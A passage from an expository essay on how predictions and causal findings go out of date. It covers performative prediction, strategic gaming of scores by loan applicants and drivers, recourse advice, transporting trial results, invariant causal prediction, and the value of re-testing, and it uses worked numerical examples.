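Together, the studies make it likely that luck caused less than half of the American decline and that trading caused much of the rest. It is still unclear how much of that trading depended on journals and how much on computers and lower costs.

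### Forecasts that alter the outcome

After a concert, a navigation system may direct drivers to an empty side road. If enough of them follow the advice, the side road jams and becomes slower than the main road. The system measured the traffic correctly, but its recommendation then changed the traffic. Unlike the traders, the drivers gain nothing from the failure, and they don't need to understand the system to cause it.

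Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey a theory of such cases that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. It does for predictions roughly what the Lucas critique does for policies. Let $\theta$ stand for the prediction rule that somebody puts into use. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ assigns to each rule the distribution of data $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that people and institutions produce in response. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the penalty for the rule's error on a case $z$, the performative risk is the average penalty on the data that the rule itself brings about:

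$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

In ordinary statistics, $\theta$ appears only in the penalty. Here it appears twice, because changing the rule also changes the cases on which it will be judged. A rule is stable if no other rule would do better on the data that it produces:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta} E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

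Somebody who uses a stable rule, collects new data and fits the rule again will get the same rule back.

Suppose a town forecasts attendance at its night market, in hundreds of visitors. A higher forecast draws more stallholders, and more stalls attract more visitors. If the town forecasts $\theta$, average attendance is $10 + 0.5\theta$. Average attendance before the first forecast was 10, so the town forecasts 10, but an average of $10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 15$ come. The town corrects its forecast to 15, and average attendance rises to 17.5.

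| Forecast | If the average is $10 + 0.5\theta$ | If the average is $10 + 1.2\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 22 |
| Third | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Eventually | 20 | Grows without limit |

In the middle column, each correction halves the forecast's distance from 20, which is the stable point because $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$. In the last column, each correction changes attendance by more than the correction itself. The only forecast that would come true there is −50, which is impossible for a number of visitors, and refitting moves the forecast away from it. A real market would eventually run out of space or customers, but until then each new forecast would be further off than the last.

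If the average outcome is $a + b\theta$, repeated refitting converges from any starting point when $b$ lies between −1 and 1. More generally, let $g(\theta)$ be the best rule for the data that $\theta$ produces. Refitting converges to a single stable point if there is a number $k$ below 1 such that, for any two rules $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\lVert g(\theta) - g(\theta') \rVert \le k\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

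Refitting must bring any two rules closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this requires a penalty that rises steeply enough around the best rule, and data that change only a little when the rule changes a little.

The simplest form of the theory also assumes that people have no memory and respond to each rule as if it were the first. The fish vendors would violate this assumption, because their response to the same inspections changed as they learned.

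### Accuracy and usefulness

The number $b$ is negative when a prediction helps to prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that predict which patients will soon be back and offer them extra care to prevent it. In a hypothetical hospital, 30% of a group of patients return if they get no extra care. The hospital provides care in proportion to the predicted risk, so when it predicts that $\theta$ per cent will return, $30 - 0.5\theta$ per cent do. It first predicts 30%, and 15% return. An analyst then refits the model to the new data and predicts 15%, so the hospital offers these patients less care and 22.5% return. With repeated refitting, the predictions settle at 20%.

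The model is accurate at 20%, but more patients return than in the first year, when it predicted 30% and only 15% returned. The original 30% is still the correct causal estimate of how many patients would return without extra care. The refitted figure includes the effect of the care that the hospital currently provides. A hospital deciding who needs help should therefore keep the original figure rather than overwrite it.

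Predictions can also bring about what they predict. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If a doctor withdraws treatment because the estimate is very high, the patient may die as a result. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would die with full treatment and all would die without it. If a model predicts 40%, doctors treat them and 40% die, but if it predicts 100%, doctors stop treatment and all of them die. Both predictions are stable. The second also has the lower performative risk, because it is never wrong about any patient, while the first cannot identify which 40% will die. Neither refitting the model nor checking its predictions against outcomes in any other way would reveal the mistake. The hospital would have to treat some of these patients despite the prediction to find it.

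Even someone who cares only about accuracy may prefer a rule that isn't stable. Suppose that attendance at the night market becomes harder to predict as the market grows, with a variance equal to the forecast. With squared error as the penalty, the performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = (10 - 0.5\theta)^2 + \theta$$

The risk is 20 at the stable forecast of 20. At a forecast of 18, an average of 19 come, so the forecast is too low by 1, but the risk falls to $1 + 18 = 19$. By forecasting slightly too low, the town keeps the market smaller and more predictable. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that an optimal rule is usually much harder to find than a stable one. The data a rule produces are enough to confirm that it is stable, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other rule.

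### Gaming a score and improving the outcome

People respond more deliberately when a prediction decides whether they get something they want. Computer scientists call this strategic classification. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who gains a fixed benefit from a favourable decision and can, at a cost, change the features it depends on. She makes the least costly change that gets her accepted, as long as it costs less than the benefit.

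A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants and wants to lend only to groups in which at least 80% repay. It notices that 500 applicants have a landline telephone and that 90% of them repay, perhaps because they have lived at the same address for years. Of the 500 without a landline, only 60% repay. The lender therefore accepts people with a landline. Applicants learn of the rule, and since a landline costs far less than a loan is worth, those without one get one. Of the 1,000 people who now have a landline, $450 + 300 = 750$ repay, or 75%, and the lender loses money.

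The new subscribers were gaming the score, because they changed the prediction without changing the outcome. If the lender had asked for savings instead, and if savings help people repay by getting them through a bad month, an applicant who saved up would have raised both her predicted and her actual chance of repaying. With the same percentages as before, 90% of all 1,000 would repay, and the lender's rule would work for twice as many people.

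The lender could predict repayment from landlines without believing that telephones make people repay their debts. Its prediction was correct until it rewarded landlines. After that, its errors stopped being random and became concentrated among the people who had adapted. This lender has a non-interference failure, while a second lender that bought the same rule a year later would have a transfer failure.

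### Whether causes are safer than signs

One possible remedy is a rule that uses only features that cause the outcome. Góis and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, such a rule makes no errors once people have responded to it.

Suppose people with a secure job repay if they have at least £1,000 in savings, and people with an insecure job repay if they have at least £3,000. The lender can see an applicant's savings but not whether their job is secure, so it can't tell who will repay among those with between £1,000 and £3,000. If it requires £3,000, and applicants will save up to £2,000 more to get the loan, everyone in that range saves enough to qualify and then repays. Those with less than £1,000 won't reach £3,000, and they would not have repaid. The rule requires more savings than many applicants need in order to repay, so it works only if they will save the extra. If applicants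 would save only another £500, the lender would reject someone with £2,000 and a secure job, who would have repaid.

Where such conditions fail, using only causes discards useful information, because signs can also help to predict the outcome. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, show that this loss can sometimes be avoided. They consider an insurer that sets a rule, after which drivers change whatever they can to get a lower premium. Adding safety features to a car lowers the true risk of an accident. Choosing a car in another colour may lower only the predicted risk, if colour and accidents happen to be correlated. A rule based on causes ignores colour, so drivers cannot lower their premium this way. Signs that drivers cannot influence are equally safe to use. Kühne and colleagues define a set of features called the stable blanket, which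 leaves out those consequences of the outcome that people can manipulate, and anything those consequences affect, but keeps other useful signs. They prove that, for two common kinds of aim drivers might have, predictions from the stable blanket are at least as good as predictions from causes alone.

Suppose a driver's risk is $R = T + e_1$, where $T$ is the part that depends on training, and past repair bills are $B = R + e_2$. The errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and normal with variance 1. Training is a cause of the risk, and the bills are a sign of it.

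| Prediction of $R$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| $T$, using the cause alone | 1 |
| $(T + B)/2$, if drivers cannot alter the bills | 0.5 |
| $(T + B)/2$, if every driver hides 4 units of bills | 4.5 |

If garages report the bills directly, the insurer halves its error by using them. If drivers can hide bills by paying cash, using the bills makes the insurer worse off once drivers hide more than about 1.4 units, at least until it refits the rule. The insurer therefore has to know what drivers can change as well as what causes accidents.

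Kühne and colleagues protect the insurer against changes in the features, but they assume that people cannot alter the way the outcome depends on its causes. Several things can break this assumption or get around it:

- The lender's own decision may affect the outcome. If it charges people with a high predicted risk more interest, they become more likely to default. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest including the interest rate in the prediction.
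- People may change a cause only for as long as somebody is watching. Kühne and colleagues mention evidence that drivers behave differently while an insurer monitors them to set their premium, which makes the prediction worse.
- People may fake the record of a cause. An applicant who borrows £3,000 from her brother on the day of the bank statement has no more savings than before. Savings are a cause of repayment, but the recorded balance is only a sign of savings.
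- The effect of a cause can drift. If rents double, £3,000 no longer carries anybody through a bad month.

Basing a rule on causes removes an important reason for it to expire, because people can no longer satisfy the rule without improving the outcome. The rule can still expire for other reasons. Góis and colleagues tested their results only on artificial data, in which they knew the causes, whereas a real lender also has to identify the causes.

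### Advice that many people follow

A lender that rejects an applicant may tell her what to change before she applies again. This advice, which researchers call recourse, can fail if the economy changes and the lender updates its model, for example. It can also fail because people follow it, which König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*.

Suppose the lender with the landline rule tells rejected applicants to get a landline. This is true when the lender says it, and the first people to follow the advice do get a loan. Some of them default, and the lender then refits its rule to data from both groups. If $n$ people have followed the advice, the share of landline owners who repay is

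$$\frac{450 + 0.6n}{500 + n}$$

This share stays at or above 80% as long as $n$ is no more than 250. If 300 people follow the advice before the lender refits, the share drops to 78.75%. The new rule then rejects people with a landline, including the 301st person, who paid for a line because the lender told her to, and the original owners, 90% of whom would have repaid.

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if everyone who follows it and would then be accepted by the old rule is also accepted by the best refitted rule, no matter how many such people are in the new data. They prove that advice is performatively valid if, once the lender knows an applicant's new features, knowing that she acted on advice wouldn't help predict whether she will repay. The landline advice doesn't meet this condition, because 60% of people who got a landline on advice repay, compared with 90% of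 other people with landlines.

They compare three ways of choosing what to recommend:

- A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change in the applicant's features that would reverse the decision.
- Causal recourse is the cheapest action that would probably reverse the decision, taking into account how one feature affects another.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse is the cheapest action that would probably make the applicant qualified, which here means able to repay.

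The first two methods may well recommend getting a telephone line, because it is cheap and the current rule rewards it. The third cannot, because a telephone doesn't help anybody to repay. In experiments by König and colleagues, advice from the first two methods often stopped working once the model was refitted, while advice from the third remained valid in a wide range of settings. In their running example, a company might advise a job applicant to take a master's degree in software engineering or to show more activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The degree would teach her something, but she can fake the activity with a program that makes daily contributions automatically, and once enough applicants do so, the company's next model will give it no weight.

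The results for improvement-focused advice assume that no hidden trait affects both the recommended feature and the outcome. Savings might not meet this condition, because careful people might both save more and repay more. Savings alone might then raise the repayment rate of rejected applicants from 60% to only 75%, instead of 90%. In that case the advice would still expire, but only after 1,000 people had followed it, four times as many as for the landline.

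For the applicant who arrives too late, this is a transfer failure. She can't protect herself by checking the rule more carefully on the day she is rejected, because the lender describes it accurately. The lender could protect her by promising to honour its advice for a year, regardless of the refitted rule. If all 500 rejected applicants took up the promise, the landline advice would leave the lender with 200 defaults. Advice to save would leave it with 50 if savings had their full effect, and 125 if they had the weaker effect.

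## When an old causal result can still be used

A lender can promise to honour its old advice, but a health authority can't guarantee that its patients won't get cars. It can still work out what its old trial implies for the town as it is now. This is called transport, which means using an effect measured in old conditions to work out the effect in new ones.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, defined the idea exactly. They assume that researchers have run an experiment in one population but can only observe a second. The effect is transportable if these data determine it in the second population under every causal model the researchers consider possible. If two possible models agree on all the data but disagree about the effect, no analysis of the data can determine it. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually list threats to generalising a result and rarely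 state the conditions that would justify it.

### Marking what may have changed

They state those conditions using a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal diagram with an extra square for each mechanism that may differ between the old setting and the new one. An arrow runs from the square to the variable whose function or random component may have changed. Leaving out a square asserts that the mechanism is the same in both settings.

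If patients may have bought cars since the voucher trial, the authority draws a square pointing to car ownership. If taxis may have become unreliable, the square points to attendance, because a voucher would then help the same patient less. A move to telephone appointments also calls for a square at attendance, because the voucher would then have no effect on it, which is an extreme case of a changed function. A square pointing to the voucher would be harmless. It would mean that different patients now obtain vouchers on their own, which doesn't matter when the authority decides who gets one.

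Suppose the only square points to car ownership. Let $z$ stand for the group a patient belongs to, with or without a car, and let a star mark the new conditions. Then

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The first factor comes from the old trial and the second from a new survey. Subtracting the result without a voucher from the result with one gives a simple rule: multiply the old effect in each group by the group's new share, and add up. For the town where only 20% of patients still have no car, this gives

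$$0.2 \times 25 + 0.8 \times 0 = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The authority gets the correct answer from a six-year-old trial and a survey of car ownership, without handing out a single new voucher. It gets the wrong answer if the square belongs at attendance:

| What has changed since the trial | Effect according to the formula | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only 20% have no car | 5 points | 5 points |
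| Taxis are unreliable | 20 points | 8 points |
| Appointments are by telephone | 20 points | 0 points |
| Only 20% have no car, and taxis are unreliable | 5 points | 2 points |

The formula updates the group sizes but keeps the effect within each group that was measured in the trial. Once taxis are unreliable, the 25 points are out of date, and a survey of car ownership can't correct them.

With a more varied trial, the authority could have corrected for this change too. Suppose the trial had included a district with an unreliable taxi firm, where vouchers added only 10 points among patients without a car. The authority could then have divided patients by taxi firm as well as by car ownership. If every firm later became as unreliable as that one, the formula would give the correct answer, $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ points, because the trial included a group that resembles the future town.

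For studies that use patients' health records, *A Statistical Framework for Understanding Causal Effects that Vary by Treatment Initiation* (2025) offers ways to measure how much of a change in an effect comes from a different mix of patients. Reweighting can correct for only that part of the change.

Pearl and Bareinboim's test can also be too strict. A flu season changes how attendance comes about, so the test requires a square at attendance, even though the flu season leaves the gain from a voucher unchanged. Their theory allows that any variable might alter the effect of any other, and they note that more results become transportable if researchers are willing to rule out some of these interactions.

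### Choosing the groups

Reweighting by the wrong characteristic can turn a result that was still correct into a wrong one. Suppose the trial had recorded who had a bus pass instead of who had a car. Of 1,000 patients, 700 had a pass and no car. Of the 300 without a pass, 100 also had no car. Vouchers therefore added 25 points among patients with a pass and about 8.3 among the rest, for an overall average of 20.

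Then the bus company replaces its passes with a phone app. Nobody has a pass any more, so the formula gives 8.3 points, but everyone who lacked a car still lacks one and the true effect is still 20. If the passes had disappeared because their holders had bought cars, it would have been wrong to keep the 20. The number of passes is the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with an example in which language skills stand in for age. They conclude that transporting a result requires knowing why two populations differ, which can't be learned from statistics alone.

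Another of their examples concerns the same place at two different times. A trial finds that a drug prevents deaths, partly by lowering a marker such as cholesterol. Manufacturers respond by selling other products that lower the marker. This reduces the drug's effect on deaths, and the problem is to work out by how much.

Here the drug itself moves patients from one group to the other, so the new group sizes have to come separately from people who take the drug and people who don't:

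$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid x)$$

With invented numbers:

| | Low marker at the time of the trial | Low marker now | Deaths if low | Deaths if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 80% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Without the drug | 40% | 75% | 6% | 12% |

In the trial, 6% of patients died with the drug and 9.6% without it, a difference of 3.6 points. The formula now gives 5.75% and 7.5%, a difference of 1.75 points, so the drug does about half as much good as before. Researchers can calculate this without repeating the trial and waiting to count deaths. The calculation assumes that the marker is as dangerous as it used to be, and that no unrecorded factor affects both the marker and deaths, or both the marker and who takes the drug. If health-conscious people take the drug and also eat well, the new figure of 85% partly reflects their diet.

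### Learning from what stayed the same

All of this relies on knowing which mechanisms have not changed. The past offers some evidence, since a relationship that held through many changes may well hold through the next. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this to search for causes. The method, invariant causal prediction, works like this:

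1. Collect data from several environments, such as different years or towns. Conditions must differ between them, but the rule that produces the outcome must not.
2. List every possible set of candidate causes, including the empty set, and use each set to predict the outcome.
3. Test whether the same prediction rule works equally well in every environment.
4. Discard the sets that fail.
5. Treat a variable as a cause only if it belongs to every set that remains.

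Suppose a clinic has three years of daily records of attendance, free rides and cups of tea sold in its café. On average, every two rides bring in one extra patient. The clinic gives more rides each year. In the third year the café raises its prices, so the share of patients who buy tea falls from 40% to 20%.

| Candidate causes | What the three years show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average attendance rises | Discard |
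| Tea | One cup corresponds to 2.5 patients, then to 5 | Discard |
| Rides and tea | The best weight for tea changes with its price | Discard |
| Rides | Each ride adds half a patient in every year | Keep |

Tea predicts attendance well within any one year, but the change in price shows that this is only because patients buy it after they arrive. Peters et al. show that the true set of causes survives the tests with high probability, so a variable that belongs to every surviving set is very probably a cause. If the three years had been identical, all four sets would have survived, including the empty one, so no variable would have belonged to every set. When conditions vary too little, the method therefore names no causes, which is better for the clinic than naming a wrong one.

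If taxis had become unreliable in the third year, even the correct set would have failed, because a ride would no longer have brought in half a patient on average. With enough data, the clinic would then reject every set. It would know not to rely on the old rule, though not what had changed.

The method can't warn of a change that didn't occur in any of the past environments, such as late taxis in a town where they had always been punctual. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) state in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that methods for finding stable relationships can prepare for specified kinds of change, but that this doesn't show they can withstand every unseen change.

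How strongly a relationship's past stability suggests that it will hold again depends on the source of the next change. Suppose the relationship has survived ten changes and the next is a random draw from the same source. With no other information, a standard rule of thumb from Laplace gives a $1/12$ chance, or about 8%, that the next change will break it.

This reasoning fails against an opponent. The smugglers' preference for gate A may have stayed the same for ten years, in every season and all weather. It would pass every test of invariance, because nobody was guarding the gate in any of those environments. The guard's arrival is a new kind of change, and the smugglers respond to it deliberately. They try other routes until one works, so they will find a way past him if one is within their reach.

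### What an adaptable agent must have learned

An agent that could handle every such change would need to know a great deal about its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They showed that if an agent makes good decisions after each of a large set of changes to its environment, an observer could use those decisions alone to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that influence how well the agent does. In that sense, the agent must have learned a causal model, whatever form its knowledge takes.

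An invented case shows how decisions reveal a model. A clinic manager decides each morning whether to hire a second receptionist. Hiring gains £100 if the clinic turns out to be crowded and loses £50 if it doesn't, so she should hire when the chance of a crowd is above one third. Without flu in the town, the chance is 10%. An observer tells her that flu has broken out with probability $q$, tries different values, and sees that she starts to hire when $q$ reaches one third. If she is deciding correctly, the chance of a crowd during a flu outbreak, $c$, must satisfy

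$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times c + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

which gives $c = 0.8$. She may never have stated this number, but she could not have switched at the right point without acting as if she knew it. Richens and Everitt's proof likewise searches for the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches.

The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions:

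- The decision affects the agent's payoff but not the environment. Hiring a receptionist doesn't make the clinic more crowded.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works. This is the case only if something relevant is hidden from the agent when it decides.
- The agent copes with every mixture of "local" changes. A local change alters the value of a variable without regard to the values of the others, for instance by fixing it or shifting it by a set amount.
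- Every variable has a finite number of possible values, and the model includes all common causes.

The agent does not have to be perfect. Regret is Richens and Everitt's term for how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. When regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. An agent that copes with fewer kinds of change would presumably reveal a less complete model.

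For an agent with outdated knowledge, the theorem's most important assumption is how much the agent knows about the change. In the interpretation closest to a transfer failure, the agent has no data from the new environment but knows exactly which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment there. To make good decisions straight away, she must understand how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

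The theorem does not cover how she would find out about the treatment if nobody told her. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a correct causal model is enough to find the best decision after a change, but here too the change has to be known. A health authority with a perfect model of cars, taxis and attendance would still expect 200 extra patients if it had not heard that taxis were now late. Most transfer failures involve this kind of ignorance. A better causal model helps the authority work out the consequences of late taxis, but the authority also needs someone to check whether taxis are running late.

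The theorem also doesn't show that training an agent on rewards will produce a causal model. If the training data fit several models, the agent can't tell which is right, so it can't adapt to all the changes. The theorem assumes that decisions don't affect the environment, so it doesn't cover windmills that slow the wind or smugglers who respond to the guard. Richens and Everitt say this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs and expect they could drop it, but they don't do so in this paper.

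### Using other experiments to update an old one

If nobody knows what has changed, a different experiment repeated at both dates may still show how much effects have changed. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *TEA-Time*, develop this idea. Suppose that free bus tickets added 8 points to attendance in the year of the voucher trial and add 4 points today. If time has affected both schemes in the same proportion, the vouchers' effect today is

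$$20 \times \frac{4}{8} = 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

The assumption is that a single factor scales every effect up or down. This is reasonable when, for example, a holiday season makes all customers more active, but wrong if taxis have become unreliable and buses have not.

Parikh and colleagues also study a shortcut that needs no repeated comparison. It estimates the factor from the average outcome in any one group that appears at both dates, such as untreated patients. Averages are easier to measure precisely than differences between groups, so the margins of error are narrower. However, the shortcut requires the factor to depend only on the date of measurement, which rules out effects that fade with time after treatment.

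They tried both methods on an archive of headline experiments from the website Upworthy, which showed readers different headlines for the same story and counted clicks. No headline appeared twice, so they sorted similar headlines into 50 groups. They then used one comparison from January 2014 and another from February to predict the effects in the other months of the year.

| Correlation between predicted and actual monthly effects | February comparison | January comparison |
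|---|---|---|
| Repeated comparison | +0.97 | −0.87 |
| Average of one group | −0.12 | +0.26 |

The repeated comparison tracked the truth almost perfectly in one case and moved in the opposite direction in the other. Two cases can't show how often the method works, and a user would have had no reason to doubt the January result based on the February one. Parikh and colleagues recommend computing both estimates and calculating how large a departure from the assumption would overturn the conclusion. In this archive, the typical month-to-month change in click rates was larger than the departure needed to make any of the four results compatible with no effect.

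In the simulations, more data made the shortcut more misleading when its assumption failed. When effects faded over time, the shortcut's 95% margins of error contained the true value in about 90% of simulations with 600 people but only 80% to 83% with 4,800, because the margins narrowed around the wrong number. When time affected each treatment differently, the margins for the version based on the untreated group never or almost never contained the true value. The repeated comparison remained reliable in both tests.

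Even the better method needs a new experiment on something at the date of interest. The authority can use it to learn about this year if somebody has tested bus tickets this year, but can't use it to predict next year.

### Keeping only the ranking

An agent choosing between actions may not need to know how large their effects are. In an invented example, a shop would sell 100 items at £9, 95 at £10 or 80 at £11, bringing in £900, £950 or £880. If demand then doubles at every price, a sales forecast based on the old figures will be badly wrong, but £10 will still be the best price. If customers instead become more sensitive to price and would buy 100, 80 or 60 items, the best price is £9.

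*Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026) builds a method on this distinction. The method compares each price with a reference price, removes changes that add the same amount to every response or multiply every response by the same factor, and keeps the shape that remains. The paper also proves a limit on the loss from using an old shape. If the old shape misstates each price's advantage over the reference by at most 3 units on the method's scale, the recommended price is at most 6 units worse than the best one.

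The online shop Taobao tested a pricing system based on this method in a randomised experiment with about 280,000 items over 26 days in 2026. In a changing market, the value of sales rose by 1.16% and the number of purchases by 1.70%, and gains this large would rarely occur by chance. The experiment compared whole pricing systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping only the shape. Taobao also retrained the system every week, so the method may not work with knowledge that is six years old. *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry* states that past data alone cannot identify a future response that is free to change in any way. In its simulations, decisions got worse as the shape itself drifted.

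### Refusing to use a model that no longer fits

An agent can check an old model instead of updating it, and fall back on something simpler when the check fails. In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) built such a controller for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. The controller learns a causal model of the task, and uses the model to advise a simpler controller only if the model's predictions have been accurate enough. After training it, they made the pole or pendulum longer and heavier.

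The final design switched off the controller's causal model for any task with more than two possible actions. The pendulum task had five, so the controller did not use the model in any of the ten pendulum runs. Because one rule chosen in advance kept the model off in all ten, they count as a single observation. Leaving the model off seems to have been wise, since forcing the controller to plan with it during development had lowered its score by 34 to 54 points, from starting scores of about −1,235 and −1,278.

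A more basic weakness is that the check can detect a learning failure but not a transfer failure, because it measures the model's errors early in training and then stays fixed. To detect a transfer failure, the controller would have to keep comparing predictions with results after the pole had changed.

In the pole experiment, runs in which the controller had learned the causal structure more accurately did not benefit more (a correlation of −0.15, easily due to chance). This is partly because the design let the model's advice reinforce the simpler controller's choice but never overrule it. Still, a high accuracy score did not show that the model was helping, so whether a model helps is worth checking separately.

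Identifying which mechanism has changed is harder than noticing that something has. Binish, Ahadh and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Causal Regulatory Networks (ECR-Net)*, fit a separate causal diagram to each period and penalise differences between neighbouring periods, assuming that only a few mechanisms change at a time. In simulations, this recovered the true diagrams better than fitting one diagram to all periods. However, each simulated change consisted of small edits, which suits the method, and the researchers told the program when the changes occurred, leaving automatic detection to later work.

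The health authority can look for changes by monitoring the conditions it knows about, which is quick and cheap. If only 40% of taxis now arrive on time, a check of ten rides will almost certainly include a late one. The authority can also keep a random control group after the rollout. With 200 patients without cars in each group, chance typically moves the estimated effect by about five points, so a fall from 25 points to 10 would usually be detectable. This comparison takes longer and leaves some patients without a voucher, but it can reveal a change nobody thought to look for. A sensible authority would monitor known conditions continuously and run the comparison occasionally.

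### What a new test is worth

Suppose that acting on an old result gains 100 if the relationship still holds and loses 40 if it has expired, while doing nothing gains 0. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it has expired. Acting without a test is worth, on average,

$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 40 = 58$$

A perfect test would let the agent act only when the relationship holds, for an expected payoff of $0.7 \times 100 = 70$. The test is worth 12 to the agent because it avoids an expected loss of $0.3 \times 40 = 12$.

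| Chance that the relationship has expired | Best choice without a test | With a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Act: 86 | 90 | 4 |
| 30% | Act: 58 | 70 | 12 |
| 50% | Act: 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 70% | Act: 2 | 30 | 28 |
| 90% | Do nothing: 0 | 10 | 10 |

A test is most useful when acting and not acting look about equally good to the agent, which here happens when the chance that the relationship no longer holds is about 71%. Above 71%, the agent wouldn't act without a test, so testing is useful only because it might show that the relationship still holds.

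Real tests make mistakes, and this reduces their value more than one might expect. Suppose a test detects 80% of expired relationships but also raises a false alarm for 10% of those that still hold. With a 30% chance of expiry, following the test is worth

$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 40 = 60.6$$

which is only 2.6 more than acting without it. If false alarms rise to 20%, following the test is worth 53.6, and the agent would do better to ignore it. In this example, wrongly giving up a gain of 100 hurts more than a loss of 40.

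Testing first also delays the scheme. If the gains and losses build up evenly over five years and a perfect test takes the first year, the agent loses a fifth of the 70 and is left with 56, less than the 58 from acting at once. The agent could instead start the scheme and run the test at the same time. It would then stop after a year if the relationship no longer held, losing 8 instead of 40, so this plan is worth $0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 8 = 67.6$. Testing first makes more sense when most of the loss comes at the beginning, for instance because the authority has to sign a five-year contract with a taxi firm.

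### Estimating the chance of expiry

The 30% has to come from somewhere. Time alone is a crude guide. A relationship that expires with a probability of 6% in any given year has about a 31% chance of having expired after six years and 52% after twelve. More specific signs should raise the estimate further:

- A condition that the effect is known to depend on has changed, such as the share of patients without a car.
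- Other people have been working on the same problem, as cardiologists were when they began to reopen blocked arteries.
- Somebody gains when the intervention fails, and has already met it elsewhere.
- The result has become widely known, and people can profit from acting on it.
- Nobody knows how the intervention works, so nobody knows which conditions to watch.

How far a sign should raise the estimate depends on how much more often it appears when the relationship has expired. Suppose patients complain about late taxis in 60% of towns where the vouchers have stopped working and in 15% of towns where they still work. If the authority hears such complaints, its estimate should rise from 30% to

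$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.15} = 63\%$$

A perfect test is then worth about 25 instead of 12. If complaints were equally common in both kinds of town, hearing them should not change the estimate.

### When the test result expires as well

If the environment merely drifts, a test result ages at about the same rate as the original finding. An opponent can make it age much faster. Suppose the agent carries out a perfect test, the relationship passes, and the opponent then adapts before the agent acts with probability $e$. The plan is worth

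$$0.7 \times \left(100 \times (1 - e) - 40 \times e\right) = 70 - 98e$$

Acting at once without a test is still worth 58 if the agent collects its gain before the opponent can respond. Testing first is therefore worse than acting at once if $e$ is above about 12%, even though the test is free and never wrong.

The test itself can cause the opponent to adapt. Even a two-week trial of a new inspection routine gives fish vendors a chance to learn it. A small trial can also give false reassurance if it threatens too few people to make evasion worth the effort.

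The agent therefore has to compare how long it takes to act on a result with how fast the opponent adapts. At the rate estimated earlier for pyrimethamine resistance in Malawi, the resistant share would grow from 13% to 17–18% in a year, so a health ministry could reasonably plan with last year's survey. The fish vendors in Chile adapted within a month, so an agency there would need evidence from the same week, or a rule that depends less on recent evidence, such as random inspections.
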